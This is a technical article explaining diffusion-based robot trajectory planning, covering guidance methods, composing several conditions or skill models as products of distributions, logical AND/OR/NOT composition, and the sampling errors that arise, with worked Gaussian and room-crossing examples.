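# Combining Several Guidance Terms and Skill Models in Diffusion-Based Planning

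## What a diffusion planner is and how guidance steers it

A diffusion planner is a program that makes a plan, usually a path for a robot, by starting from random numbers and removing noise in many small steps until a usable path remains. Diffusion models first became popular for generating images, and they adapt easily to plans because a list of positions over time is a grid of numbers, just as an image is. Guidance adds a correction at each step so that the finished path also earns a reward, ends at a goal or stays clear of an obstacle.

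Fatemi, Liang and Fioretto (2026), in *Training-Free Diffusion Planning with Analytical Local Scores*, describe two older families of motion planner. Sampling-based planners connect random collision-free points, which tends to give jagged paths that need smoothing, and they take longer to find paths through narrow passages. Optimisation-based planners adjust an initial path until its cost is low, so the result depends heavily on that initial path. A diffusion planner refines the whole path at once, and one model can represent several quite different routes. However, it needs a large collection of recorded paths, often works only on maps like those in the recordings, and may still break safety constraints.

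Suppose a point robot has to cross a square room from left to right, with a round pillar, half a metre in radius, in the middle. We have several thousand recorded crossings, half passing above the pillar and half below. Each crossing is a trajectory of 64 positions with two coordinates each, so 128 numbers. The planner has only these lists of numbers, with no map and no formula for the pillar.

### Learning to remove noise

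Training begins by spoiling the recordings. Write $\tau_0$ for a recorded trajectory and $k$ for a noise step between 1 and $K$. The training program mixes the trajectory with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$\tau_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,\tau_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $k$ grows. At small $k$ the crossing looks jittery, and at $k=K$ almost nothing of it is left. The noise level $\sigma_k=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_k)/\bar\alpha_k}$ is the ratio of noise to surviving path. (Fatemi and colleagues skip the shrinking and write a noisy plan as the plan plus $\sigma$ times noise, which is equivalent after rescaling.) A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ is trained to estimate the noise from the noisy trajectory $\tau_k$ and the step number $k$, by minimising the average squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k,k)\|^2$.

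That regression yields the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy trajectory. The score is an arrow in the 128-dimensional space of paths, and it points towards noisy paths that are more probable given the recordings. As Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, set out, the network's output is the score up to a known factor:

$$\nabla\log p_k(\tau_k)\approx-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k,k)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}$$

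Solving the mixing formula for $\tau_0$ gives the clean estimate, the model's best guess of the finished trajectory at that noise level (many papers call it the Tweedie estimate):

$$\hat\tau_0=\frac{\tau_k-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k,k)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}$$

The clean estimate is an average over all the clean trajectories that could have produced the noisy one, so it may not resemble any of them. As a toy example, suppose we track only the robot's height as it passes the pillar, and every recorded crossing is at either +1 or −1 metre. The exact clean estimate for a noisy height $y$ is then $\tanh(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,y/(1-\bar\alpha_k))$. For $y=0.5$ late in sampling, with $\bar\alpha_k=0.9$, the estimate is 1.00 metre, which is a valid upper crossing. For the same $y$ early in sampling, with $\bar\alpha_k=0.1$, it is 0.17 metre, which is inside the pillar. Even a perfectly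 trained planner therefore passes through a stage where its clean estimate is a collision, and any cost computed on the estimate at that stage applies to a path the planner will never output.

### Running the steps backwards

Sampling starts from pure noise $\tau_K$ and works down to $\tau_0$. At each step the program computes the clean estimate and then puts back slightly less noise than it found. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that one formula covers a whole family of samplers:

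$$\tau_{k-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{k-1}}\;\hat\tau_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{k-1}-\eta_k^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k,k)+\eta_k z$$

Here $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\eta_k$ sets its scale. Setting $\eta_k=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_{k-1})/(1-\bar\alpha_k)}\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k/\bar\alpha_{k-1}}$ gives the original sampler, DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model). Setting $\eta_k=0$ gives DDIM, the deterministic sampler of Song and colleagues. Both use the same trained network.

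In the room example, the initial noise alone determines which side of the pillar a DDIM path takes. With DDPM, the fresh noise can still switch a half-formed path to the other side while the noise level is high. DDIM can also skip steps. On images, Song and colleagues used it to generate good samples 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM, which normally took 1,000 steps, each requiring a pass through the network. Speed matters more in robot planning than in image generation because a robot usually carries out the first action of its plan, observes again and then replans.

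The sampler denoises all 64 positions together, so the end of the path can influence its beginning. After every denoising step, it overwrites the first position with the robot's actual position, and it can fix the last position at a goal in the same way. The network fills in the rest, much as an image model fills a hole in a photograph.

### Steering with a gradient

Suppose people are at work in the lower half of the room and the robot should pass above the pillar. The unguided planner does so half the time. Let $y$ stand for "this trajectory has the wanted property". Bayes' rule, in gradient form, gives

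$$\nabla\log p_k(\tau_k\mid y)=\nabla\log p_k(\tau_k)+\nabla\log p_k(y\mid\tau_k)$$

since the remaining factor, $p(y)$, does not depend on the trajectory. The network already supplies the score of the noisy trajectory. Only the gradient of $\log p_k(y\mid\tau_k)$ is missing, and a separate classifier can provide it. This is classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced for images in 2021. The sampler swaps the network's noise estimate for

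$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k,k)-\omega\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\nabla\log p_k(y\mid\tau_k)$$

and carries on as before. The guidance weight $\omega$ multiplies the added gradient.

Planners usually put a reward or a cost where the classifier was. Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, give the common form. If an unguided step draws $\tau_{k-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, the guided step draws it from

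$$\mathcal N(\mu_k+\omega\,\Sigma_k\,g,\;\Sigma_k),\qquad g=\nabla\log h(\tau_k)$$

where $h$ is large for trajectories with high reward or low cost. With a penalty for coming close to the workers, $g$ points upward for every waypoint near them, and each step nudges those waypoints up. DDIM has no covariance to scale the nudge, so there the guidance has to enter through $\tilde\epsilon$.

The weight $\omega$ acts as an exponent. Guidance aims at the distribution $p(\tau)\,h(\tau)^\omega$, which the sampler reaches only approximately. Suppose $h$ is three times as large for an upper crossing as for a lower one. With $\omega=0$ half the plans go above, with $\omega=1$ three quarters do, with $\omega=2$ nine in ten, and with $\omega=4$ about 99 in a hundred. Larger weights therefore make the plans less varied. In a toy mixture of three Gaussian classes, Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance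 pushed each class away from the others and concentrated most of its probability in a small region.

Guidance with a single gradient term has several known weaknesses. A classifier has to be trained on noisy data, so an off-the-shelf one rarely works. A hand-written cost has a similar problem, because it is of little use on a path that is mostly noise and, as the pillar example shows, can be misleading on an estimate of the clean path made early in denoising. Ho and Salimans also compare classifier guidance to an adversarial attack, which searches for inputs that fool a classifier. In a planner with a learned reward model, the analogous failure is a bad path that the model scores highly.

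The best guidance weight $\omega$ depends on the task, so users have to tune it for each one. Jeon and colleagues tested a maze in which the agent must pick up gold lying off the shortest route, and the best weight changed with the distance between the gold and the route the planner would have taken unguided. They also describe tasks in which no weight works well. When the reward has several peaks, following the gradient leads to a nearby one, even if a distant one is higher. A rule such as "go through this point on the way" gives the sampler no smooth gradient to follow.

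The balance between model and guidance also shifts as the noise falls. Fatemi and colleagues prove that when the noise level $\sigma$ is small, the score of a noise-smoothed allowed region is roughly the vector to the nearest allowed point, divided by $\sigma^2$. For a waypoint 0.1 metre outside the region, the score's magnitude is about 10 at $\sigma=0.1$ and 1,000 at $\sigma=0.01$. A cost gradient with a fixed weight does not grow like that. If the learned score behaves similarly around the recorded crossings, as it should where training went well, it outweighs the guidance in most conflicts late in denoising. A penalty would then probably be good at choosing among plans that resemble the recordings but poor at forcing a plan that does not.

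### Steering by contrast

Ho and Salimans wanted the effect without the classifier. Their method, classifier-free guidance, shows the network the property $y$ alongside each trajectory during training and blanks it out at random some of the time. One network then gives two predictions, one conditioned on $y$ and one unconditioned (written with $\varnothing$), and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

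$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k,\varnothing,k)+\omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k,y,k)-\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k,\varnothing,k)\big]$$

At $\omega=0$ the label has no effect, at $\omega=1$ the result is the plain conditioned model, and above 1 the sampler overshoots in the direction that distinguishes the wanted plans from the rest. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) uses this convention. Ho and Salimans write $(1+w)$ times the conditioned prediction minus $w$ times the unconditioned one, so their $w=0$ is $\omega=1$ here. This difference is easy to miss when copying a weight from one paper into another's code.

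The bracket can replace the classifier gradient because, again by Bayes' rule, the gradient of $\log p(y\mid\tau)$ equals the conditioned score minus the unconditioned one. This identity holds for exact scores, but Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two trained network outputs is in general not the gradient of any classifier. The probabilistic interpretation is therefore only a guide to what the formula does.

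In the room, someone would label each recording "above" or "below" and then ask for "above". The planner uses no reward gradient and needs no separate value model. Ajay and colleagues chose the method partly for that reason, since estimating long-run reward from fixed data is notoriously unstable. However, the labels must exist at training time. If a table later appears in the room, no label covers it and the planner needs new data and retraining, whereas a cost function that penalizes being near the table takes a few lines of code.

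### Diffuser and its successors

Diffusion planning goes back to Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues introduced in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022). Earlier model-based reinforcement learning typically learned a model of how the world responds to actions, then planned with it using a classical trajectory optimiser. This combination worked less well in practice than in theory. Diffuser moved most of the optimiser's work into the learned model, so that sampling a trajectory became nearly the same as planning. *Diffusion Model for Planning*, a review of 41 papers by Ubukata, Li and Tei (2024), calls Diffuser the pioneering study of the field.

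Diffuser's design, which generates states and actions together, is now outdated. The Decision Diffuser of Ajay and colleagues generates only states, and a small second network, an inverse dynamics model, works out the action that leads from one state to the next. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained over 6,000 models to compare such choices. Their recommended planner uses a Transformer network to plan states several time steps apart, and it averages 83.2 on a set of simulated ant-robot mazes, compared with 13.3 for Diffuser. The Diffuser figure comes from earlier literature, and the two planners differ in several parts, so the gap does not measure the effect of any single change.

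Lu and colleagues found that drawing many unguided plans and keeping the one that a learned critic rates highest can beat guided sampling. But selection can only return plans that the unguided planner already produces, so it will not help much if only one plan in a million satisfies the request.

Some work in 2026 aims to speed up planning, as in *Accelerating Human-Aware Robot Trajectory Generation via Diffusion and Consistency Distillation* (2026), and some aims to plan without training data. Fatemi and colleagues compute the score directly from obstacles, smoothness, speed limits and the distances between robots, and report planning for 300 robots among 100 obstacles in under six seconds. They acknowledge that such a planner has no information about which feasible path a demonstrator would prefer.

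### Several requirements, longer tasks

Real requests usually contain several requirements. A robot might have to pass above a pillar, stay a metre from the workers, keep under a speed limit and reach the door within ten seconds. Each requirement can supply a gradient, and the obvious way to combine them is to add the gradients. *Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning* (2026) adds its costs in this way. Adding scores corresponds to multiplying probability distributions, and it can produce combinations that were not requested in training. Ajay and colleagues trained a model on robot trajectories that each satisfied one of two conditions, ending inside the larger of two concentric circles or ending outside the smaller one. When given both conditions at once, the model produced paths that ended in the ring between the circles. This ring is easy to reach and satisfies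 both conditions, but there may be no path that meets both the speed limit and the ten-second deadline. In that case, a sum of gradients favours whichever requirement has the larger weight.

The other difficulty is length. The recordings show a robot crossing one room, so crossing five rooms and opening two doors on the way requires a trajectory several times longer than any in the data. Changing the weights on the guidance terms can't make up for the missing recordings. The data does contain short crossings and door-openings, which separate skill models could learn and a planner could try to join end to end.

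## Writing a task as a product of distributions

When a planner adds several guidance terms, the product of distributions that it aims at begins with the prior, which the diffusion model learned from the recorded trajectories. Each requirement then contributes a factor, a function that gives a trajectory a large number if it meets the requirement and a small number, or zero, if it does not:

$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\;p(\tau)\,h_1(\tau)\,h_2(\tau)\cdots h_n(\tau)$$

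The normalising constant $Z$ is the total of the product over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z$ is infeasible for trajectories of 128 numbers, but sampling doesn't require it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and $Z$ drops out of the gradient because it is the same for every trajectory.

The idea goes back to *Products of Experts* (Hinton, 1999), which multiplies several simple models together and renormalises the result. Each model, or expert, needs to capture only one property of the data. For sentences, one expert could ensure that the tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. A sentence that breaks either rule gets a low probability from one expert and therefore from the product. In a mixture, which averages the experts, a high probability under one expert is enough. A product can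 also be much sharper than any of its experts, whereas mixing always makes a distribution vaguer.

Hinton fitted a product of 15 experts to points clustered on a grid, with one grid position left empty. Samples from the fitted product appeared at the empty position too, because the experts had learned the rows and columns separately. A composed planner could reach new goals in the same way. Such a sample is a correct generalisation if the position is empty only because nobody recorded that combination, but it is a collision if a pillar stands there. Multiplying the distributions does not distinguish the two cases.

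### Turning requirements into factors

In *Diffusion Policies for Generative Modeling of Spacecraft Trajectories*, Briden, Johnson and colleagues (2025) write a whole rocket landing as a product of diffusion models, cost factors and constraint factors. They trained the diffusion model on landings with many touchdown points. To choose among these points, they multiply the model by a risk map of the ground, which acts only on the last state of the trajectory. The map doesn't depend on the physics of descent, so changing it requires no retraining.

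The same paper shows how to turn an inequality into a factor. The craft has to stay inside a cone above the landing site, and $v$ measures how far it is outside (negative if it is inside). Briden and colleagues replace $v$ with the smooth function $\log(1+e^v)$, square it and use the result as a penalty. Because of the smoothing, the penalty is already about 0.48 before scaling at the edge of the cone, where $v=0$, so plans that only narrowly satisfy the limit are still penalized.

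Most requirements on a finished trajectory fit one of four patterns:

| Requirement | Factor | What it adds to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the robot's position | Zero unless the first state matches | Nothing; the sampler overwrites the state |
| Keep a cost $C(\tau)$ low | $e^{-\lambda C(\tau)}$ | $-\lambda\nabla C(\tau)$ |
| Stay in an allowed region | 1 inside, 0 outside | Zero inside, no usable gradient outside |
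| Match a label $y_i$ from the training data | $p(\tau\mid y_i)/p(\tau)$ | $s_i-s_0$ |

### The composed score

The last row of the table needs a derivation. Suppose the recordings carry labels such as "passes above the pillar" or "arrives within ten seconds", and the network has learned to generate trajectories for one label at a time. The planner now has to satisfy $n$ labels at once. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, worked out the answer for images. Bayes' rule gives

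$$p(\tau\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\;\propto\; p(\tau)\,p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\tau)\;=\;p(\tau)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid\tau)$$

The equality on the right assumes that the labels are independent once the trajectory is known. Applying Bayes' rule again to each label gives $p(y_i\mid\tau)\propto p(\tau\mid y_i)/p(\tau)$, and so

$$p(\tau\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\;\propto\;p(\tau)\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{p(\tau\mid y_i)}{p(\tau)}$$

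Taking the gradient of the logarithm, and allowing each label its own weight, yields the composed score:

$$s=s_0+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(s_i-s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the score of the unconditional model, $s_i$ is the score of the model conditioned on label $y_i$, and $w_i$ is the guidance weight for $y_i$. As with a single guidance term, each weight acts as an exponent on its factor. Bayes' rule corresponds to setting every $w_i$ to 1. With a single label, the formula reduces to classifier-free guidance.

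The formula also applies to the network's noise estimates, which are proportional to the scores. *Unsupervised Compositional Concepts Discovery with Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) gives the simplest case, two conditions at unit weight, where the combined estimate is the sum of the two conditional estimates minus the unconditional one. Ajay and colleagues use the general formula for trajectories, with one shared weight for all labels. Each denoising step needs $n+1$ network evaluations, one for each of the $n$ labels and one without a label.

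### Counting the prior twice

Adding the conditional scores without the subtraction corresponds to a plain product of $n$ conditionals, which counts the prior $n$ times because each conditional model already contains it.

A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the positions where a robot stops along a corridor in the recordings follow the prior $\mathcal N(0,1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. We add two soft requests, to stop near 2 and to stop near 4, each with precision 1 (precision is one divided by the variance). When Gaussians are multiplied, their precisions add and the new mean is the precision-weighted average of the old means. Combining the prior with the first request gives the conditional $\mathcal N(1,\tfrac12)$, and combining it with the second gives $\mathcal N(2,\tfrac12)$.

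The correct combination uses the prior once and each request once. It has precision 3 and mean $(0+2+4)/3=2$, so it is $\mathcal N(2,\tfrac13)$. Multiplying the two conditionals counts the prior twice and gives precision 4 and mean 1.5. The resulting distribution, $\mathcal N(1.5,\tfrac14)$, is too close to the recordings and too narrow. The composed score corrects this by subtracting the extra prior score. The three scores at position $x$ are $s_0=-x$, $s_1=-2(x-1)$ and $s_2=-2(x-2)$, and $s_1+s_2-s_0=-3(x-2)$, which is the score of $\mathcal N(2,\tfrac13)$.

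The error grows with the number of requests. With ten requests for position 4, the correct distribution is centred on 3.64. The plain product of the ten conditionals is still centred on 2, as each conditional is, but its variance has shrunk to 1/20, so adding requests concentrates the plans more tightly around the wrong position.

*Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models* (Du, Li and Mordatch, 2020), an influential predecessor of Liu and colleagues' method, has this flaw. Du and colleagues trained networks that assign each image $x$ an energy $E(x)$, with $p(x)\propto e^{-E(x)}$, so adding energies multiplies distributions. To combine concepts such as "smiling" and "male", they multiply the conditional distributions without dividing out the prior, which is exact only if the prior is flat. Liu and colleagues' 2022 method does divide out the prior.

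The subtraction also disappears whenever the weights add up to one. In the corridor, weights of ½ and ½ give $\mathcal N(1.5,\tfrac12)$, a compromise between the two conditionals that is no narrower than either. Hinton discusses such weighted combinations under their older name, logarithmic opinion pools. They suit cases where several models estimate the same thing, but when a planner has separate requirements, each should usually count in full.

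Hand-written factors avoid the problem because a cost function contains no prior, whereas a trained model may contain one. Dividing out the prior also assumes that all the conditional models share it, which is true of a single network trained with different labels but doubtful for networks trained on different data. Liu and colleagues report limited success in composing diffusion models trained on different datasets, perhaps partly because the models lack a common prior.

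### When the labels are independent

The derivation assumed that the labels are independent given the trajectory. Labels such as "passes above the pillar" and "stays out of the lower half of the room" are related, but only through the trajectory. If each label is a fixed function of the finished trajectory, then the trajectory determines every label, and learning one label provides no further information about another. Each probability $p(y_i\mid\tau)$ is then 0 or 1, and their product is exactly the joint probability.

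The assumption can fail when labels depend on something outside the trajectory. Suppose the trajectory contains only the robot's positions, and two labels indicate whether each of two workers complained. Both labels depend on how crowded the room was that day, so they remain related even when the robot's path is known.

The independence assumption also fails, much more often, for noisy trajectories, and the sampler needs a score for those at every step but the last. A noisy trajectory doesn't determine the finished one, and the labels all depend on the finished one, so they can be correlated. In the earlier toy example, with crossings at +1 or −1 metre, the early clean estimate of 0.17 metre corresponds to a 59% chance of an upper crossing. "Passes above the pillar" and "stays out of the lower half" are both true of exactly the upper crossings, so the chance that both hold is also 59%. Multiplying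 the two probabilities gives about 35%, and the composed score pushes the path upwards twice as hard as it should. Late in sampling the chance is nearly 100% and the discrepancy vanishes. At intermediate noise levels, the composed score is generally not the true score of the noisy target, which makes sampling from the product harder than the formula suggests.

Ajay and colleagues assume in their main text that the labels are independent given the finished trajectory, but the derivation in their appendix assumes independence given the noisy one. They also observe that the assumption need not hold strictly in practice, provided some trajectory satisfies all the labels. If none does, their planner generates incoherent behaviour. Strictly, the product is then zero everywhere and defines no distribution, but the learned score still gives a direction at every point, so the sampler returns a plan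 anyway.

### AND, OR and NOT

Multiplying factors corresponds to a logical AND. Given "a dog" and "the sky" as separate conditions, Liu and colleagues' method generated a dog-shaped cloud, because the whole image had to fit both descriptions. An ordinary model given the single prompt "a dog and the sky" drew a dog under the sky. Ajay and colleagues conditioned a four-legged robot's plans on two running gaits, bounding and pacing, which the robot cannot use at the same moment. The resulting plans switched between them, and a classifier assigned about 60% of the time steps to one gait and nearly 40% to the other. This is useful, but it is closer to using some of each gait than to a logical AND.

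Combining conditions with AND can lose accuracy even when the conditions are compatible. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 synthetic pictures of simple objects, each labeled with the position of just one object. When they requested objects at one, two or three positions, a classifier found all of them in 86%, 59% and 31% of the generated pictures, compared with 71%, 28% and 7% for the earlier energy-based method. If the model met each position independently 86% of the time, it would get two right in 75% of pictures and three right in 65%, so errors on single conditions don't fully explain the drop. The training pictures contained up to five objects each, so scenes with three objects were familiar and only the combined request was new.

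The loss was smaller with trajectories. In the task with two concentric circles, Ajay and colleagues' planner always met either condition alone and met both together 91% of the time. They also trained a planner on 10,000 demonstrations of a robot arm arranging blocks, each showing one block above another, then asked it to put three blocks in a given order. It succeeded in 60% of stacking tasks and 67% of rearrangement tasks, about as often as with a single condition (58% and 63%).

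OR corresponds to adding distributions. A robot that may leave by either of two doors needs a distribution with probability at both. Sampling from such a mixture is easy in isolation, because the program can pick a door at random and run that door's model. It is harder when the OR is one factor inside a larger product, because then the sampler needs its score:

$$s_{\text{or}}=\sum_i r_i\,s_i,\qquad r_i=\frac{\pi_i\,p(\tau\mid y_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p(\tau\mid y_j)}$$

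where $\pi_i$ is the intended share of option $i$. The weights $r_i$ depend on the probabilities themselves, and a score network supplies only their gradients. Energy-based models come closer, but an energy determines the probability only up to an unknown constant. Adding 3 to one of two energies leaves that model's own samples unchanged, yet it turns an even split between the options into roughly 95 to 5.

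Du and colleagues assume that the constants are equal, and estimates for their own models were similar. They tested OR with two target positions for an object. Alone, one model put the object in its target position 88% of the time, and the other did so 82% of the time. The combination put the object in the first position in 43% of pictures and in the second in 41%, almost exactly half of each model's rate. Liu and colleagues define only AND and NOT for diffusion models.

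NOT is the least reliable of the three. Both groups implement it by dividing by $p(\tau\mid y_1)$ to obtain trajectories with property $y_2$ but without $y_1$. The quotient may not be a distribution. For example, dividing $\mathcal N(0,1)$ by $\mathcal N(0,\tfrac12)$ subtracts their precisions, $1-2=-1$, and leaves a function proportional to $e^{x^2/2}$, which grows without limit away from zero. Its integral is infinite, so no constant $Z$ can normalise it. Its score is $+x$, which pushes every sample outwards, faster the further it is from zero.

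Division does not express "not". The probability that a trajectory lacks the property is $1-p(y_1\mid\tau)$, which never exceeds 1. If one path has a 1% chance of the unwanted property and another a 0.1% chance, this complement rates them almost equally, at 0.99 and 0.999, but division favors the second by a factor of ten. Division therefore still strongly favors paths that are less likely to have the property, even when all the paths are already acceptable.

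Du and colleagues found that negation on its own led to chaotic textures, so they always pair it with a second, wanted concept and raise the divisor to a small power, 0.01. In the Gaussian example, any power below ½ gives a proper distribution, but a small power also weakens the negation. In their test, objects placed at a requested position had a particular colour in 20% of pictures. Adding "not that colour" reduced this to 10%, and position accuracy fell from 98% to 87%. Negation of this kind makes an unwanted property less common without excluding it, so it can't guarantee that a plan avoids collisions, although robot planners do use it to steer away from constraint violations.

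### Separate experts for the objective and the constraints

A motion planning task splits naturally into a goal and a set of constraints. *Sampling-Based Constrained Motion Planning with Products of Experts* (Razmjoo, Xue et al., 2024) uses one expert for each. The optimality expert is a Gaussian over action sequences, not a diffusion model. The feasibility expert is a function of the robot's state and action that equals 1 where the constraints hold and 0 elsewhere. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences from the product of the two, so the candidates should already be feasible when it computes their costs. It then shifts the Gaussian towards the lower-cost candidates and repeats.

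The main alternatives to a product of experts are to add a penalty for violations to the cost, or to move each infeasible sample to the nearest feasible point. Moving samples tends to pile them up along the edges of the obstacles. Razmjoo and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 random start and goal positions in a flat obstacle course. With 16 candidates per step, the penalty method reached the goal in 46% of trials, moving the samples in 70%, and the product of experts in 96%. With 512 candidates the figures were 93%, 96% and 100%, so on this course the main advantage of the product is that it needs fewer samples. In a narrow corridor between two wavy lines, the penalty method succeeded in 55% of trials even with 512 candidates, while the product succeeded in all of them.

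Keeping the experts separate also lets people change one without changing the other. In a cylinder-pushing task, the feasibility expert had learned which pushes move the object, but it had never encountered the obstacle that was added later. The optimality expert handled the obstacle through its cost, and the robot succeeded in 95% of trials with 16 candidates, against 89% for the penalty method. Feasibility constraints can also be combined. For two constraints with 0/1 functions $f_1$ and $f_2$, the product $f_1f_2$ is AND, and $f_1+f_2-f_1f_2$ is OR, where the subtraction avoids double-counting points that satisfy both. Repeating a 0/1 constraint in an AND has no effect, since $1\times1=1$ and $0\times0=0$, whereas repeating a soft penalty doubles its weight.

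A product of distributions rules out unsafe plans only if at least one expert assigns them a probability of exactly zero. Razmjoo and colleagues also tried learning the feasible region with a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution. In the obstacle course this reached 74% with 16 candidates, barely better than moving the samples. They attribute this to distortion introduced by the flow and to smooth distributions never quite reaching zero. For example, suppose a learned expert gives 0.001 inside a pillar and 1 outside it. If the objective makes the straight line through the pillar 10,000 times as probable as the detour, the product still makes the collision ten times as probable. A diffusion model trained on safe trajectories is also a smooth expert, so multiplying it in reduces the probability of an unsafe plan by a finite factor,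 which a strong enough objective can outweigh.

Razmjoo and colleagues get their near-exact zeros by storing the function as a compressed table over a grid of states and actions. This works for one time step of a low-dimensional robot. However, their method has to start from the full grid to build the table, and they acknowledge that it is poorly suited to higher-dimensional systems. For a whole trajectory of 128 numbers, even ten grid values per number would mean $10^{128}$ entries.

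## Sampling from the product

The composed score is exact for finished trajectories, but a sampler spends nearly all its steps on noisy ones. At those steps it needs the score of the noised product, which comes from multiplying the experts first and adding noise afterwards. Adding the networks' outputs reverses that order, because each network has learned the score of its own distribution with the noise already in it. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, set the two quantities side by side. For experts $q_1$ and $q_2$, the sampler needs

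$$\nabla\log\int q_1(\tau_0)\,q_2(\tau_0)\,p(\tau_k\mid\tau_0)\,d\tau_0$$

but the sum of the scores is

$$\nabla\log\int q_1(\tau_0)\,p(\tau_k\mid\tau_0)\,d\tau_0+\nabla\log\int q_2(\tau_0)\,p(\tau_k\mid\tau_0)\,d\tau_0$$

where $p(\tau_k\mid\tau_0)$ adds the noise. In the first expression, a single clean trajectory has to be likely under both experts. In the sum, each expert averages over clean trajectories of its own, and these may be quite different from the other expert's.

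### Two Gaussian experts

If both experts are $\mathcal N(0,1)$, their product is proportional to $e^{-x^2}$, which is $\mathcal N(0,\tfrac12)$. A noisy sample is the clean one plus Gaussian noise of variance $v$ ($\sigma_k^2$ in the earlier notation), so the noised product is $\mathcal N(0,\tfrac12+v)$. Each noised expert is $\mathcal N(0,1+v)$ with score $-x/(1+v)$. The summed score is therefore $-2x/(1+v)$, which is the score of $\mathcal N(0,\tfrac{1+v}{2})$. The two variances are equal at $v=0$, but at $v=99$ the noised product has variance 99.5, while the summed score corresponds to a variance of 50.

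When the noise variance $v$ falls by a small amount $\delta$, a sampler with fresh noise (DDPM with many small steps) updates $x$ to $x+\delta s+\sqrt\delta\,z$. The deterministic sampler (DDIM) updates it to $x+\tfrac{\delta}{2}s$. In this example, both samplers start at $v=99$ with samples of variance 100.

With fresh noise, the summed score multiplies $x$ by $1-2\delta/(1+v)$ at each step and the noise adds $\delta$ to the variance $V$. For small $\delta$ this gives

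$$\frac{dV}{dv}=\frac{4V}{1+v}-1,\qquad V(v)=\frac{1+v}{3}+C(1+v)^4$$

The starting variance fixes $C$ at about $6.7\times10^{-7}$, so at $v=0$ the variance is almost exactly 1/3.

The deterministic sampler multiplies $x$ by $1-\delta/(1+v)$ at each step, so $dx/dv=x/(1+v)$ and $x$ is proportional to $1+v$. As $v$ falls from 99 to 0, every sample shrinks by a factor of 100, so the variance falls from 100 to 0.01. If we use the true score $-x/(\tfrac12+v)$ in the same two calculations, both samplers end with a variance of 0.50.

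An expert $\mathcal N(0,1)$ with weight $w$ has variance $1/w$. Exact sampling would therefore produce a variance of 1/3 if each of the two experts had weight 1.5, and 0.01 if each had weight 50. The relative error grows with more experts. With three, the correct variance is 1/3, but the sampler with fresh noise gives 1/5 and the deterministic one gives 0.0001.

For a planner, this means too little variety, as if the weights were higher. A planner that draws a batch of plans and keeps the best one depends on variety. Let $x$ be the distance in metres from the centre of a wide doorway at which a robot passes, and suppose that a box blocks the middle 60 centimetres. If the planner sampled the product correctly, 67% of its plans would miss the box. With fresh noise, 60% miss it, and with the deterministic sampler, only about 0.3% do.

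Subtracting a shared prior makes the error much smaller. In the earlier corridor example, where the correct combination was $\mathcal N(2,\tfrac13)$, the composed score at high noise pulls samples towards 3, because it adds the shifts of 1 and 2 that the two requests cause separately. As the noise falls, the score gradually pulls them towards 2 instead, but too late to correct the error completely. Starting from a mean of 0 and a variance of 100 at $v=99$, the sampler with fresh noise ends with mean 2.24 and variance 0.29, and the deterministic sampler ends with mean 2.28 and variance 0.25. Exact sampling with both requests weighted 1.5 would give mean 2.25 and variance 0.25.

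Ordinary classifier-free guidance has the same flaw, even with only one label. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) analyzes a Gaussian example with a conditional variance of 1 and an unconditional variance of 2. At a guidance weight of 3, the target variance is 0.5, but the paper's formulas give 0.39 for the sampler that adds fresh noise and 0.25 for the deterministic sampler. A weight tuned with one sampler therefore has a different effect with another.

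### When the plain sum is right

The error vanishes if the terms act on separate parts of the plan. Suppose a model plans for two robots in separate rooms and represents each robot's plan with 128 numbers. One label means that robot A passes above its pillar, and the other means that robot B leaves by the left door. If the robots moved independently in the recordings, the model conditioned on B's label gives the same score for A's numbers as the unconditional model. The composed score for A's numbers is then $s_A+s_0-s_0=s_A$. This holds at every noise level because the noise on A's numbers is independent of the noise on B's.

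*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. It assumes that the coordinates split into disjoint groups, one per expert plus a remainder, and that the groups are independent under a background distribution. Under each expert, the coordinates outside its own group must have the same distribution as under the background and be independent of the group. Ordinary reverse diffusion with the composed score then samples each expert's group from exactly the distribution that expert gives it, which the paper calls a projective composition. The planner doesn't need a list of which coordinates belong to which expert.

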